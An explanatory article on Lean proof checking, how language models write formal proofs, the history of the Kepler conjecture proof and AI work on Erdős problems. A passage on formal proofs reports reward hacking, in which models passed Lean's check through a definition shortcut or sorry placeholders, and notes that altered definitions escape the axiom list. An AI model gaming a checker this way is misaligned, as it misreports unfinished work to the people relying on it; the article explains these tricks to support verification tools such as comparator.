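# AI in mathematics: proof-checking software, language models and how far their proofs can be trusted

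## How a computer checks a proof, and where language models come in

A proof assistant is a program in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. It checks that every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic, down to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians call a proof that passes this check a formal proof. The idea is decades old, and early proof assistants include Automath, Mizar, Isabelle and Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025). Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began later, at Microsoft in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres among the results that now have formal proofs.

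For most of that history the work was slow, and the Kepler conjecture alone took about 20 work-years. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it faster since 2025 because they can write proofs both in ordinary mathematical English and in Lean's code. An "AI proof" in the news may therefore be either a text for human readers or a program that a proof assistant has checked, and companies often publish both at once.

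### A small theorem, from statement to kernel

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean applies the same kind of check to logic by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that a piece of code has the type its author declared.

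If p holds and q holds, then "q and p" holds. This very small theorem is a variant of one in the *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial.

```
theorem swapped (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line is the statement. `Prop` is Lean's word for a proposition, so p and q stand for any two propositions. The theorem assumes a proof of each, named `hp` and `hq`. The conclusion comes after the last colon, and `∧` means "and". The three lines below the statement are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof.

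As the user types, the editor shows what remains to be proved, which Lean users call the goal. At the start the goal is `q ∧ p`. `And.intro`, the basic rule for "and", combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of `a ∧ b`. Applying the rule backwards splits the goal in two, first q and then p. The line `exact hq` closes the goal q with the assumed proof of q, `exact hp` does the same for p, and no goals remain. If those two lines were swapped, Lean would stop with an error at `exact hp`, because a proof of p does not prove q.

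The tactics are only a recipe. From them Lean builds the proof itself, the proof term, which for this theorem is one line long:

```
fun p q hp hq => And.intro hq hp
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns the two proofs joined in the other order. Lean fills in a few details and passes the term to the kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel never runs the tactics. It works out the term's type, starting with the innermost expression. The rule `And.intro` needs a proof for each half of the statement. Here the left is `hq`, a proof of q, and the right is `hp`, a proof of p, so the inner expression has the type `q ∧ p`. The whole function therefore has the type "for all propositions p and q, if p, then if q, then q and p". The kernel compares this type with the statement on the first line. The two match, so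 Lean adds the theorem to its proved results.

Nobody would write research mathematics by hand in this much detail, and stronger tactics cover longer stretches of a proof. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, De Moura (2026) used four instructions to prove that the square of an odd number n is odd. They unpack the assumption that n = 2k + 1, unfold the definition of "odd", give 2k² + 2k as the number whose double plus one should equal n², and leave the remaining algebra to `grind`, a tactic that combines several automatic solvers. The user writes only one word for the algebra, but the kernel receives a term that spells it out.

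### Why the kernel is small

Most of Lean lies outside the kernel: the editor, the parser, the tactics, and the elaborator, which translates what the user wrote into a much simpler core language. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel can be very small because this core language is so simple. A bug in a tactic may stop it from finding a proof or make it produce a wrong term, which the kernel then rejects. But a bug in the kernel could let Lean accept a false theorem, and since anything follows from a contradiction, that one theorem could be enough to "prove" any other. A short kernel gives the people who read it a decent chance of catching such a bug.

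It also lets outsiders write their own kernels. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to doing this, explains that Lean can export a finished proof for a separately written program to recheck. Several such external checkers now exist. Lecture notes from MIT compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them to confirm that they are right, regardless of who found them or how. For the same reason, a proof from an AI system is no harder to check than the same proof from a mathematician.

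A proof that the kernel accepts is only as reliable as the logic the kernel applies. Lean uses a form of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions, while mathematicians usually learn set theory as their foundation. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to encode standard set theory in this calculus, and how to encode a dialect of the calculus in set theory with some additional very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore affect much more than Lean, and few mathematicians worry that there is one.

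### Axioms, sorry and Mathlib

Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms beyond the core logic, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains what each is for.

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, so that one can stand in for the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. If they sort whole numbers by the remainder on division by 7, the axiom makes the class of 4 and the class of 11 the same object. It also yields the principle that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.
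- `Classical.choice` produces an object from a bare proof that such an object exists, with no method for finding it. Combined with the other two it gives the law of the excluded middle, "p or not p", which ordinary proofs by contradiction need.

Mathematicians use the principles behind Lean's three standard axioms daily without noticing. Any other axiom deserves attention, because Lean lets users declare new ones, including false ones, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem rests, including those that enter through its lemmas. Some proofs hand a calculation to ordinary compiled code outside the kernel, which the list shows as an axiom with `_native` in its name. Anyone who accepts such a proof is also trusting Lean's compiler.

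The same command shows whether a proof is unfinished. A mathematician sketching a long argument can write `sorry` in place of any missing piece, and Lean issues a warning and carries on as though the piece were there. People build large formal proofs this way, starting with an outline full of `sorry` and replacing each one in turn. The editor puts a double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but Lean's reference manual warns that the tick appears even if a lemma the theorem depends on still contains a `sorry`. The axiom list shows the gap as `sorryAx`.

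Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, the main shared library. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite it from Mathlib. Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017. By Hales's figures, in October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes its coverage as most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. The definitions matter as much as the theorems, because human reviewers have checked them. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions is therefore far easier to trust than one whose author had to write new ones.

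### How language models write proofs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes how likely every possible next token is, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, including a good deal of mathematics, and then train it further by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Before answering, current systems write long drafts in which they try approaches and abandon them, and many copies can work on one problem together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a run by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which a model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens on a single problem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

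Nothing in this process guarantees that a step is valid. The model has learned what proofs look like as well as how they work, and a false step can read exactly like a true one, as in an old schoolroom fallacy. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b. Cancel the common factor to get a + b = b, which becomes 2 = 1 when b = 1. Each step looks like ordinary algebra, but the cancellation is invalid because a − b is zero. In Lean, the theorem that permits cancelling takes an extra input, a proof that the factor is not zero, and no such proof exists here. Research papers can run to a hundred pages of steps like that one, with most of the side conditions left to the reader.

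People make the same mistakes. De Moura's talk includes an example from Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. A step in one of his published papers needed n − 3 to be greater than zero, but he had only established that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3 and therefore n − 3 = 0. A routine Lean tactic for inequalities failed at that step, and Tao added a footnote to the paper.

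Mathematicians and AI companies use language models for proofs in three main ways, which differ in what catches the errors.

**Prose proofs.** The model writes an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and a mathematician or another model has to read it. Either can miss errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 project that ran an AI system over 700 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It flagged 212 candidate solutions, and of the 200 that the project graded, 63 were correct. Newer models do better, but the amount of grading needed to find those 63 may be more telling than the success rate.

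**Formal proofs with feedback from the checker.** Here the model writes Lean code and Lean checks it. Lecture notes from a 2026 mini-course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, describe a loop in which the model proposes a tactic, Lean returns either the new goal or an error message, and a search program chooses what to try next. In the small theorem above, a model that tried `exact hp` first would get an error showing that the goal was still q, and could correct itself. One prover, Goedel-V2, solved 88.1% of a benchmark without feedback from Lean's errors and 90.4% with it. Developers also train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Because no person has to grade the proofs, the loop can run millions of times.

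It also relies entirely on the check. A model rewarded whenever the software accepts a file will sometimes find a way to get a file accepted without a proof, which researchers call reward hacking. Gusev and Bernal Neira give two examples from 2026. In one swarm of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled, because they relied on placeholders like `sorry`. The axiom list would expose the placeholders but not the altered definitions, which change what the theorem means without changing its axioms.

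In **autoformalization**, a language model takes mathematics already written in prose and translates it into Lean. Hales calls this a practical reality as of 2026 and lists several milestones. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported producing 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering much of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, which was about 500,000 lines long before pruning cut it to 200,000. By May a group at Meta had formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

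Working mathematicians now do this with their own papers. Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, had two joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026. He distinguishes autoformalization, where the model does nearly everything, from a semi-automatic version in which a person guides the definitions and statements. He estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that the models had formalized his papers correctly. Checking requires much less skill than writing the proofs, but it is the part of the work that still needs a reader who knows what the theorem was supposed to be.

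### Four questions for a proof "checked in Lean"

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years introducing Lean to his colleagues, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his blog, Xena Project. The post lists four questions to ask when someone claims a proof was "checked in Lean", especially if an AI system wrote the code. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the theorem as stated? And, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

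**The statement.** Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard offers a definition in Lean with the name `FermatsLastTheorem`. With the letters changed, its content is this:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This definition means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. The statement is false, although it looks right. Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0, so x = y = z = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the definition because a statement can be well formed without being true. A correct version must also require x, y and z to be greater than zero. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports that the theorem Anthropic's formal proof establishes includes this condition.

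Someone would notice Buzzard's mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. The opposite error is worse, because it leaves a theorem that is true but much too easy to prove. The VIASM notes include a theorem that assumes both that p is prime and that p = 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is, and Lean accepts it. The same flaw can be harder to see in research code. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formalization in the kinetic theory of gases whose statement covered a class of functions that turned out to contain only the zero function. Lean accepted it before a human reviewer caught the flaw.

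Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended meaning, because that meaning exists only in the prose and in the heads of its readers. If Mathlib already contains all the notions a theorem uses, an expert can often check the match by reading a few lines. Otherwise it can be a large job. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs notions that Mathlib does not yet contain, and Buzzard reports that one recent attempt just to state it in Lean relied on over 10,000 lines of new code. De Moura holds that a human must still read the formal statement and confirm "this is what I meant". Gusev and Bernal Neira would let AI agents do the comparison too, with someone rechecking a random sample to learn how often people and agents get it wrong.

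Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process all of its files and build and check the proofs in them. A new version of Lean comes out every month, and old code often breaks. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, therefore asks for a complete project that records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses. It also asks whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors even if Lean never opens that file. The largest AI-written proofs need more memory than an ordinary computer has. Lean code can also run arbitrary commands while it compiles, so Buzzard puts AI-written projects in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot delete his files.

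A Lean project can compile without proving the theorem it claims to prove. The crudest example, from the Lean community's checklist, is to define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it. A proof may also rely on a `sorry` or on an axiom the author added. Lean's notation is so flexible that an author can even redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

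Reading the axiom list catches the first kind of trick, and a tool named comparator catches redefinitions. Someone trustworthy writes a short challenge file containing the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the AI system's solution in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement, with every definition the statement uses unchanged and only permitted axioms. Lean's manual recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem, so it won't catch a misstatement there.

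**Errors in the kernel.** The last possibility is that the proof is invalid and the kernel accepted it because of a programming error. Lean's kernel had such an error in 2026, which played a part in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture described below. To guard against this, users can run the exported proof through other kernels as well. Lean now ships with four besides its own, including nanoda, written independently in the programming language Rust, and con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. A false proof would have to get past all of them. Even then, according to the manual, users must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that the kernels do not share an error, and that no one made a mistake in writing the challenge file.

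The later cases raise these questions in turn. In the classification of finite simple groups, the main question is about the statement, which rests on thousands of lines of definitions. In the Collatz episode, it is about the kernel. The Navier–Stokes proof adds another question, whether the argument in the paper is the same as the one in the code. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises all four questions. The first case, the Kepler conjecture, dates from before this software was in common use, when twelve referees tried to check the proof themselves.

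## The Kepler conjecture: a proof that referees could not certify

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that the pyramid in which grocers now stack oranges is the tightest possible packing of equal balls. It fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement, however irregular, fills more. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed to have proved it, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to his argument. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the dispute made the research area "toxic" for a few years. Because of that history, he hoped for a quick review when he and Sam Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

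The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. Fukui (2026) puts the submission at about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a psychiatrist's history of how mathematicians accept proofs. The proof rules out every possible counterexample. It first cuts space into cells around the balls, which turns a question about infinitely many balls into one about a single ball and its near neighbours. If some packing filled more than 74% of space, the neighbours of one ball would form a pattern that Hales could draw as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. One program listed more than 5,000 candidate graphs. Another showed for each graph that no actual balls could form the pattern, because their distances and angles would have to satisfy contradictory inequalities. The argument also needed about a thousand harder inequalities,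 which a third program proved.

In an account quoted in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias says the referees checked many individual claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time. They became convinced of the approach but could not check all the computations, and they gave up after years of work. They were reportedly "99% certain" that the proof was correct. The main paper appeared in 2005 with a caveat from the referees, and the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors also announced that, for computer-assisted proofs, referees might not go through the computer part line by line but would examine what the authors had done to keep errors out.

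### What referees usually check

Most papers get far less scrutiny than that. Fukui collects what mathematicians and sociologists have written about refereeing. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading journals and found that they first ask for quick opinions on whether a result is important. The check for correctness comes later, takes much longer and does not guarantee that the result is correct. A study by Grear found that published mathematics does not have notably fewer errors than other fields, though its journals print very few corrections. None of this measures how often referees miss mistakes, and Benedikt Löwe has shown that the rate can't be inferred from agreement between referees.

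Refereeing can work very well when enough people care about the result. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and questions from one referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair. Few papers are read that closely. Fukui also describes how Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, noticed a false lemma central to one of his major papers only years after publication. Voevodsky blamed mathematicians' habit of not checking hard technical arguments by someone they trust, and spent his last years on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

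### From one program to a general kernel

Mathematicians had faced the problem of checking a computer proof before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe had published a proof in 1879, but it had a fatal flaw that nobody found for eleven years. Appel and Haken used a repaired version of his approach. They listed small patches of map, at least one of which must occur in any smallest map that needs five colours. A computer then confirmed that each patch is reducible, meaning that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so can the map containing the patch. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist, so four colours are enough for every map.

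Rerunning the program proves little, as Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Formal Proof* (2008), because a programmer's mistake will give the same wrong answer every time. In 2000, he began by proving the correctness of some code from a simpler 1990s version of the proof of the four-color theorem. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether his formal description of "correct" was itself right. The only solution he saw was to formalize the entire proof, text and code together, and he finished in 2005 using Coq.

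Gonthier wrote the program that tests for reducibility inside Coq and proved a general theorem that whenever the program returns "true" for a patch, the patch is reducible. He then had Coq run the program on all 633 patches. The 137 largest need about 20 million cases each, but the formal proof for one of them is two lines long, because it cites the general theorem and has Coq do the computation. Gonthier's readers had to trust Coq's kernel rather than, as in 1976, code that Appel and Haken had written for one problem. The kernel also checks everyone else's Coq proofs, so an error in it has many more chances to show up.

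### Flyspeck

Hales announced a similar project for his own theorem in January 2003, while the referees were still at work. He named it Flyspeck, from the initials FPK for "Formal Proof of Kepler", and admits that it grew out of his frustration with the referees. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work, mainly in HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines. They finished in August 2014. The proof took 20 work-years and half a million lines of code, which made it one of the largest formal proofs of its time.

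The formal statement is short. Take balls of radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two points of V are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius 1 has 1/r³ of the volume of a ball of radius r, so dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, where the second term tends to zero as r grows. The team chose this version because it needs only counting and distances, so readers don't also have to check a theory of volume. They also proved simple facts about the underlying definitions, such as a familiar series for π, as evidence that the terms mean what a reader would expect.

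The inequalities were the hardest part. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the team used interval arithmetic, which calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds. Hales and colleagues give the example of x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. In that range, arctan x lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so the crudest bounds on the difference are −0.11 and 1.22, which leave its sign unclear. Using the slope at the midpoint and a limit on how fast the slope changes gives better bounds of 0.108 and 0.927, so the difference must be positive. Where the bounds were still too loose, the software cut the range into smaller pieces and tried again. This produced more than 23,000 inequalities. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours because each arithmetic operation was a chain of logical steps.

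Ruling out the graphs took less computation, because ordinary software could search for contradictions and HOL Light only had to check the ones it found. For example, no numbers satisfy all four of the conditions x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. Multiplying the third condition by 0.704 and adding the fourth shows that 1.704x + 0.0003y is at most 8.22, but the first two conditions make it at least 8.52. Finding the multiplier 0.704 takes some work, but checking it takes only a line. Flyspeck needed 43,078 checks of this kind, on much larger systems, and HOL Light completed them in about 15 hours.

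Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs was complete, but the rest of the team had no practical way to move that proof into HOL Light, so they translated the statement by hand and added it to HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project, though the translation was routine. Mark Adams, who audited the proof and replayed its main part in another proof assistant, recommended that auditors assume malicious intent, since someone under pressure might exploit a flaw to finish on time.

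Flyspeck made the theorem certain, but it only partly settled whether the 1998 proof, which the referees were 99% sure of, was correct. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot vouch for the 1998 version, which has never been completely checked. They corrected hundreds of small errors, and a more serious one in the most technical part of the original text. They also found a bug in the old program that listed the graphs. It had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

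### A theorem whose author had doubts

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, challenged the Lean community to verify a central theorem of condensed mathematics because, Fukui writes, he was unsure of his own proof. Johan Commelin led the effort, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and its participants completed the formal proof in July 2022. The volunteers took 19 months to remove an expert's doubt about recent, highly abstract research, whereas twelve referees had failed to settle the Kepler proof in several years.

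### What a proof is for

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal proof was the wrong goal. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to each other, rephrasing it, generalizing it and using it. As an example, they described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who reached contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The American result gained support only after other people produced a third proof.

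Their real target was program verification, which means proving that software does what its designers intended. They predicted that it was "bound to fail", because nobody would read such long and dull proofs and an unread proof can convince no one. They thought a program that checked real software automatically would always answer "NOT VERIFIED". They were right that people would not read the proofs, and hardly anyone will ever read the half a million lines of Flyspeck. But people believe the result because they can examine the kernel and run the check again. Verification has also produced working software. A comment under Lipton's later blog post *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) quotes a team that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. The team found bugs in every compiler it tried, but after six processor-years it had found no wrong-code errors in the formally verified part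 of one called CompCert.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that what people want from a program is informal, so turning it into a specification requires an informal step. Formalization cannot remove that step. Gonthier ran into the problem in 2000, and Lipton was still asking in 2019 who proves that the specification is correct. For the Kepler conjecture, the step from the informal statement to the formal one is small enough to check in a few minutes, which is one reason mathematics turned out to be easier to formalize than most software.

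In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof of the four colour theorem brought an empirical element into mathematics. Traditionally a proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's computer calculation, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something closer to an experiment. Critics replied that mathematics had always contained an empirical element, since a long calculation by hand is also only as reliable as the person doing it.

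Formalization has reduced the empirical element, but Tymoczko was right that it exists. Gonthier defends proof checkers on the empirical grounds that they run on many inputs, so experience shows whether they work. Mathematicians also test definitions on examples until they trust them. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The definition of "prime" allowed no primes. Testing it on a prime would have exposed the mistake.

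William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought the argument about certainty missed the point. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argued that mathematicians produce human understanding and that theorems are only part of it. He believed people had disliked the four colour proof because it explained so little, and that few of them really doubted it. As evidence, he described his own early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved a series of striking theorems, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Interesting questions remained, but he had written his proofs in a style that few could learn from.

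*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote this essay without its context. Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized his work as an example of insight published without enough proof. He wrote that experts had quickly come to believe Wiles's proof from its high-level ideas, "long before details could be checked". The experts were right about the theorem, but the proof they believed had the gap that Katz's questions exposed. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", meaning honesty about what an author has proved.

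Thurston predicted the development of formal proof well. He called it mostly irrelevant at the time, but expected interactive software for it to become part of a mathematician's normal working environment "in not too many years", though this took about three decades. He also warned that the real burden would be agreeing on definitions, and Flyspeck alone had to deal with three slightly different libraries for lists.

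It is harder to say whether formalization helps anyone understand a theorem. Lipton contrasts Hales's proof with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the packing problem in eight dimensions, which others understood within days and extended to 24 dimensions within a week or so. The comparison is a little unfair, because one of the inequalities behind the Kepler proof has settled two other open problems in geometry. The people who did the formalizing also learned a good deal from it. Gonthier found what seems to be a new way to define when a map is flat, and says that making every step explicit forced him to understand why the proof worked. Hales asked himself each week whether to formalize the existing argument or improve it, and until shortly before the end improving it was always the better choice. Both men learned this through years of work that AI systems can now do in days.

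## The Erdős problems: language models that search for proofs with a checker

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who travelled constantly, staying with one colleague after another and posing problems, most of them about whole numbers, sets or graphs. They appear in more than a thousand papers and many letters, and he promised cash for some of the answers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website for his own use. Erdős was often vague, so Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of each problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By August 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, ranging from minor questions that nobody had seriously tried to answer to conjectures central to whole fields. AI companies and hobbyists now use the list as a test, partly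 because language models do better in these areas than in most of mathematics.

### October 2025: solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to search the literature. When he typed in one of the Erdős problems, "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work for OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven. Sellke posted the results in October 2025, describing the ten problems as "listed as open". But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades, in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

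Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, as The Decoder explains, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Nobody had got the mathematics wrong. The false claim was about who had solved the problems, which a proof assistant doesn't check.

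The search itself had worked well. Solutions to these problems may be in obscure papers or use different terms from the problem, which makes them hard to find by keyword. A wrong suggestion does little harm, since anyone can open the paper and check whether the theorem is there. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature search. Terence Tao, who started the public page where this count is kept, saw such time-saving work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

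GPT-5 also contributed to at least one new solution that autumn. Problem 848 asks how large a set of numbers up to N can be if ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for every a and b in the set. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on form such a set, because ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25. Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro for ideas, building on comments that three people had left on Bloom's site. As he and Sellke recount in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the model's attempt contained many errors, but its main idea was sound and Sawhney quickly turned it into a proof. They describe the result as a key step from GPT-5 "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". With this method an expert has to check every attempt, but a proof assistant can take over that job.

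### Lean's verdict as a training reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first well-known system to learn mathematics mainly from a proof assistant. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model coupled to AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

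Mathematicians had written very little Lean for a model to practise on, whereas a chess program can generate its own games to learn from. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from English into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that about a million problems, from middle-school to olympiad level, yielded a training set of 80 million formal ones. A bad translation does little damage at this stage, because even if the Lean statement differs from the original problem, the model can still learn from a correct proof of it.

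A second model then tries to prove or disprove each statement, searching one tactic at a time with Lean's feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the reward as 0 or 1, depending on whether the proof is correct. DeepMind trains the model on each verified proof, so it can then solve harder problems, and those proofs are also used for training.

A reward of 0 or 1 gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), about another system trained on Lean's feedback, describes choosing problems to avoid this. The model writes a group of proofs for the same statement, and the training compares each proof's reward with the group's average. If Lean accepts two proofs out of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes score 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives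 about +1.7 and −0.6, and the training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the two that succeeded. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the developers picked problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries.

AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a single problem. It generates variations of the problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs Lean accepts until it can solve the original. DeepMind used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and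 some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points within the contest's time limits, writing its proofs in ordinary language, so Lean was evidently not essential for problems at this level. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists had to grade the proofs, which is practical for six problems and much less so for several hundred.

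### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues published *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, the first large test of this kind of search on open problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file containing a theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts an agent may edit.

The simplest version runs an ordinary language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a short loop. The model works on the problem, changes a few lines, and tries again using any error message from Lean. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds comments on what it found, and a new session starts from there. Many copies run separately, and all stop once one has a complete proof. SafeVerify, a tool similar to comparator, then checks the result. For encouragement, the prompt includes the story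 of George Dantzig, who as a student mistook two famous open problems in statistics for homework and solved them.

The full version also lets the model send small goals to AlphaProof and has the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is more promising, so a cheaper language model compares them in groups of seven and gives each a rating like a chess player's. The ratings affect only where the agents look next, so a bad rating can waste time but can't get a false proof accepted.

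Problem 125 shows how the search works. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the same for base 4. Erdős and his co-authors asked in 1996 whether sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all numbers, however far one counts. There are more than enough pairs for this to be possible. But sometimes a power of 3 comes close to a power of 4, as 3⁵ = 243 does to 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest of B below 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 206 and 243. The agent's proof uses closer and closer coincidences to show that this share falls as near to zero as one likes.

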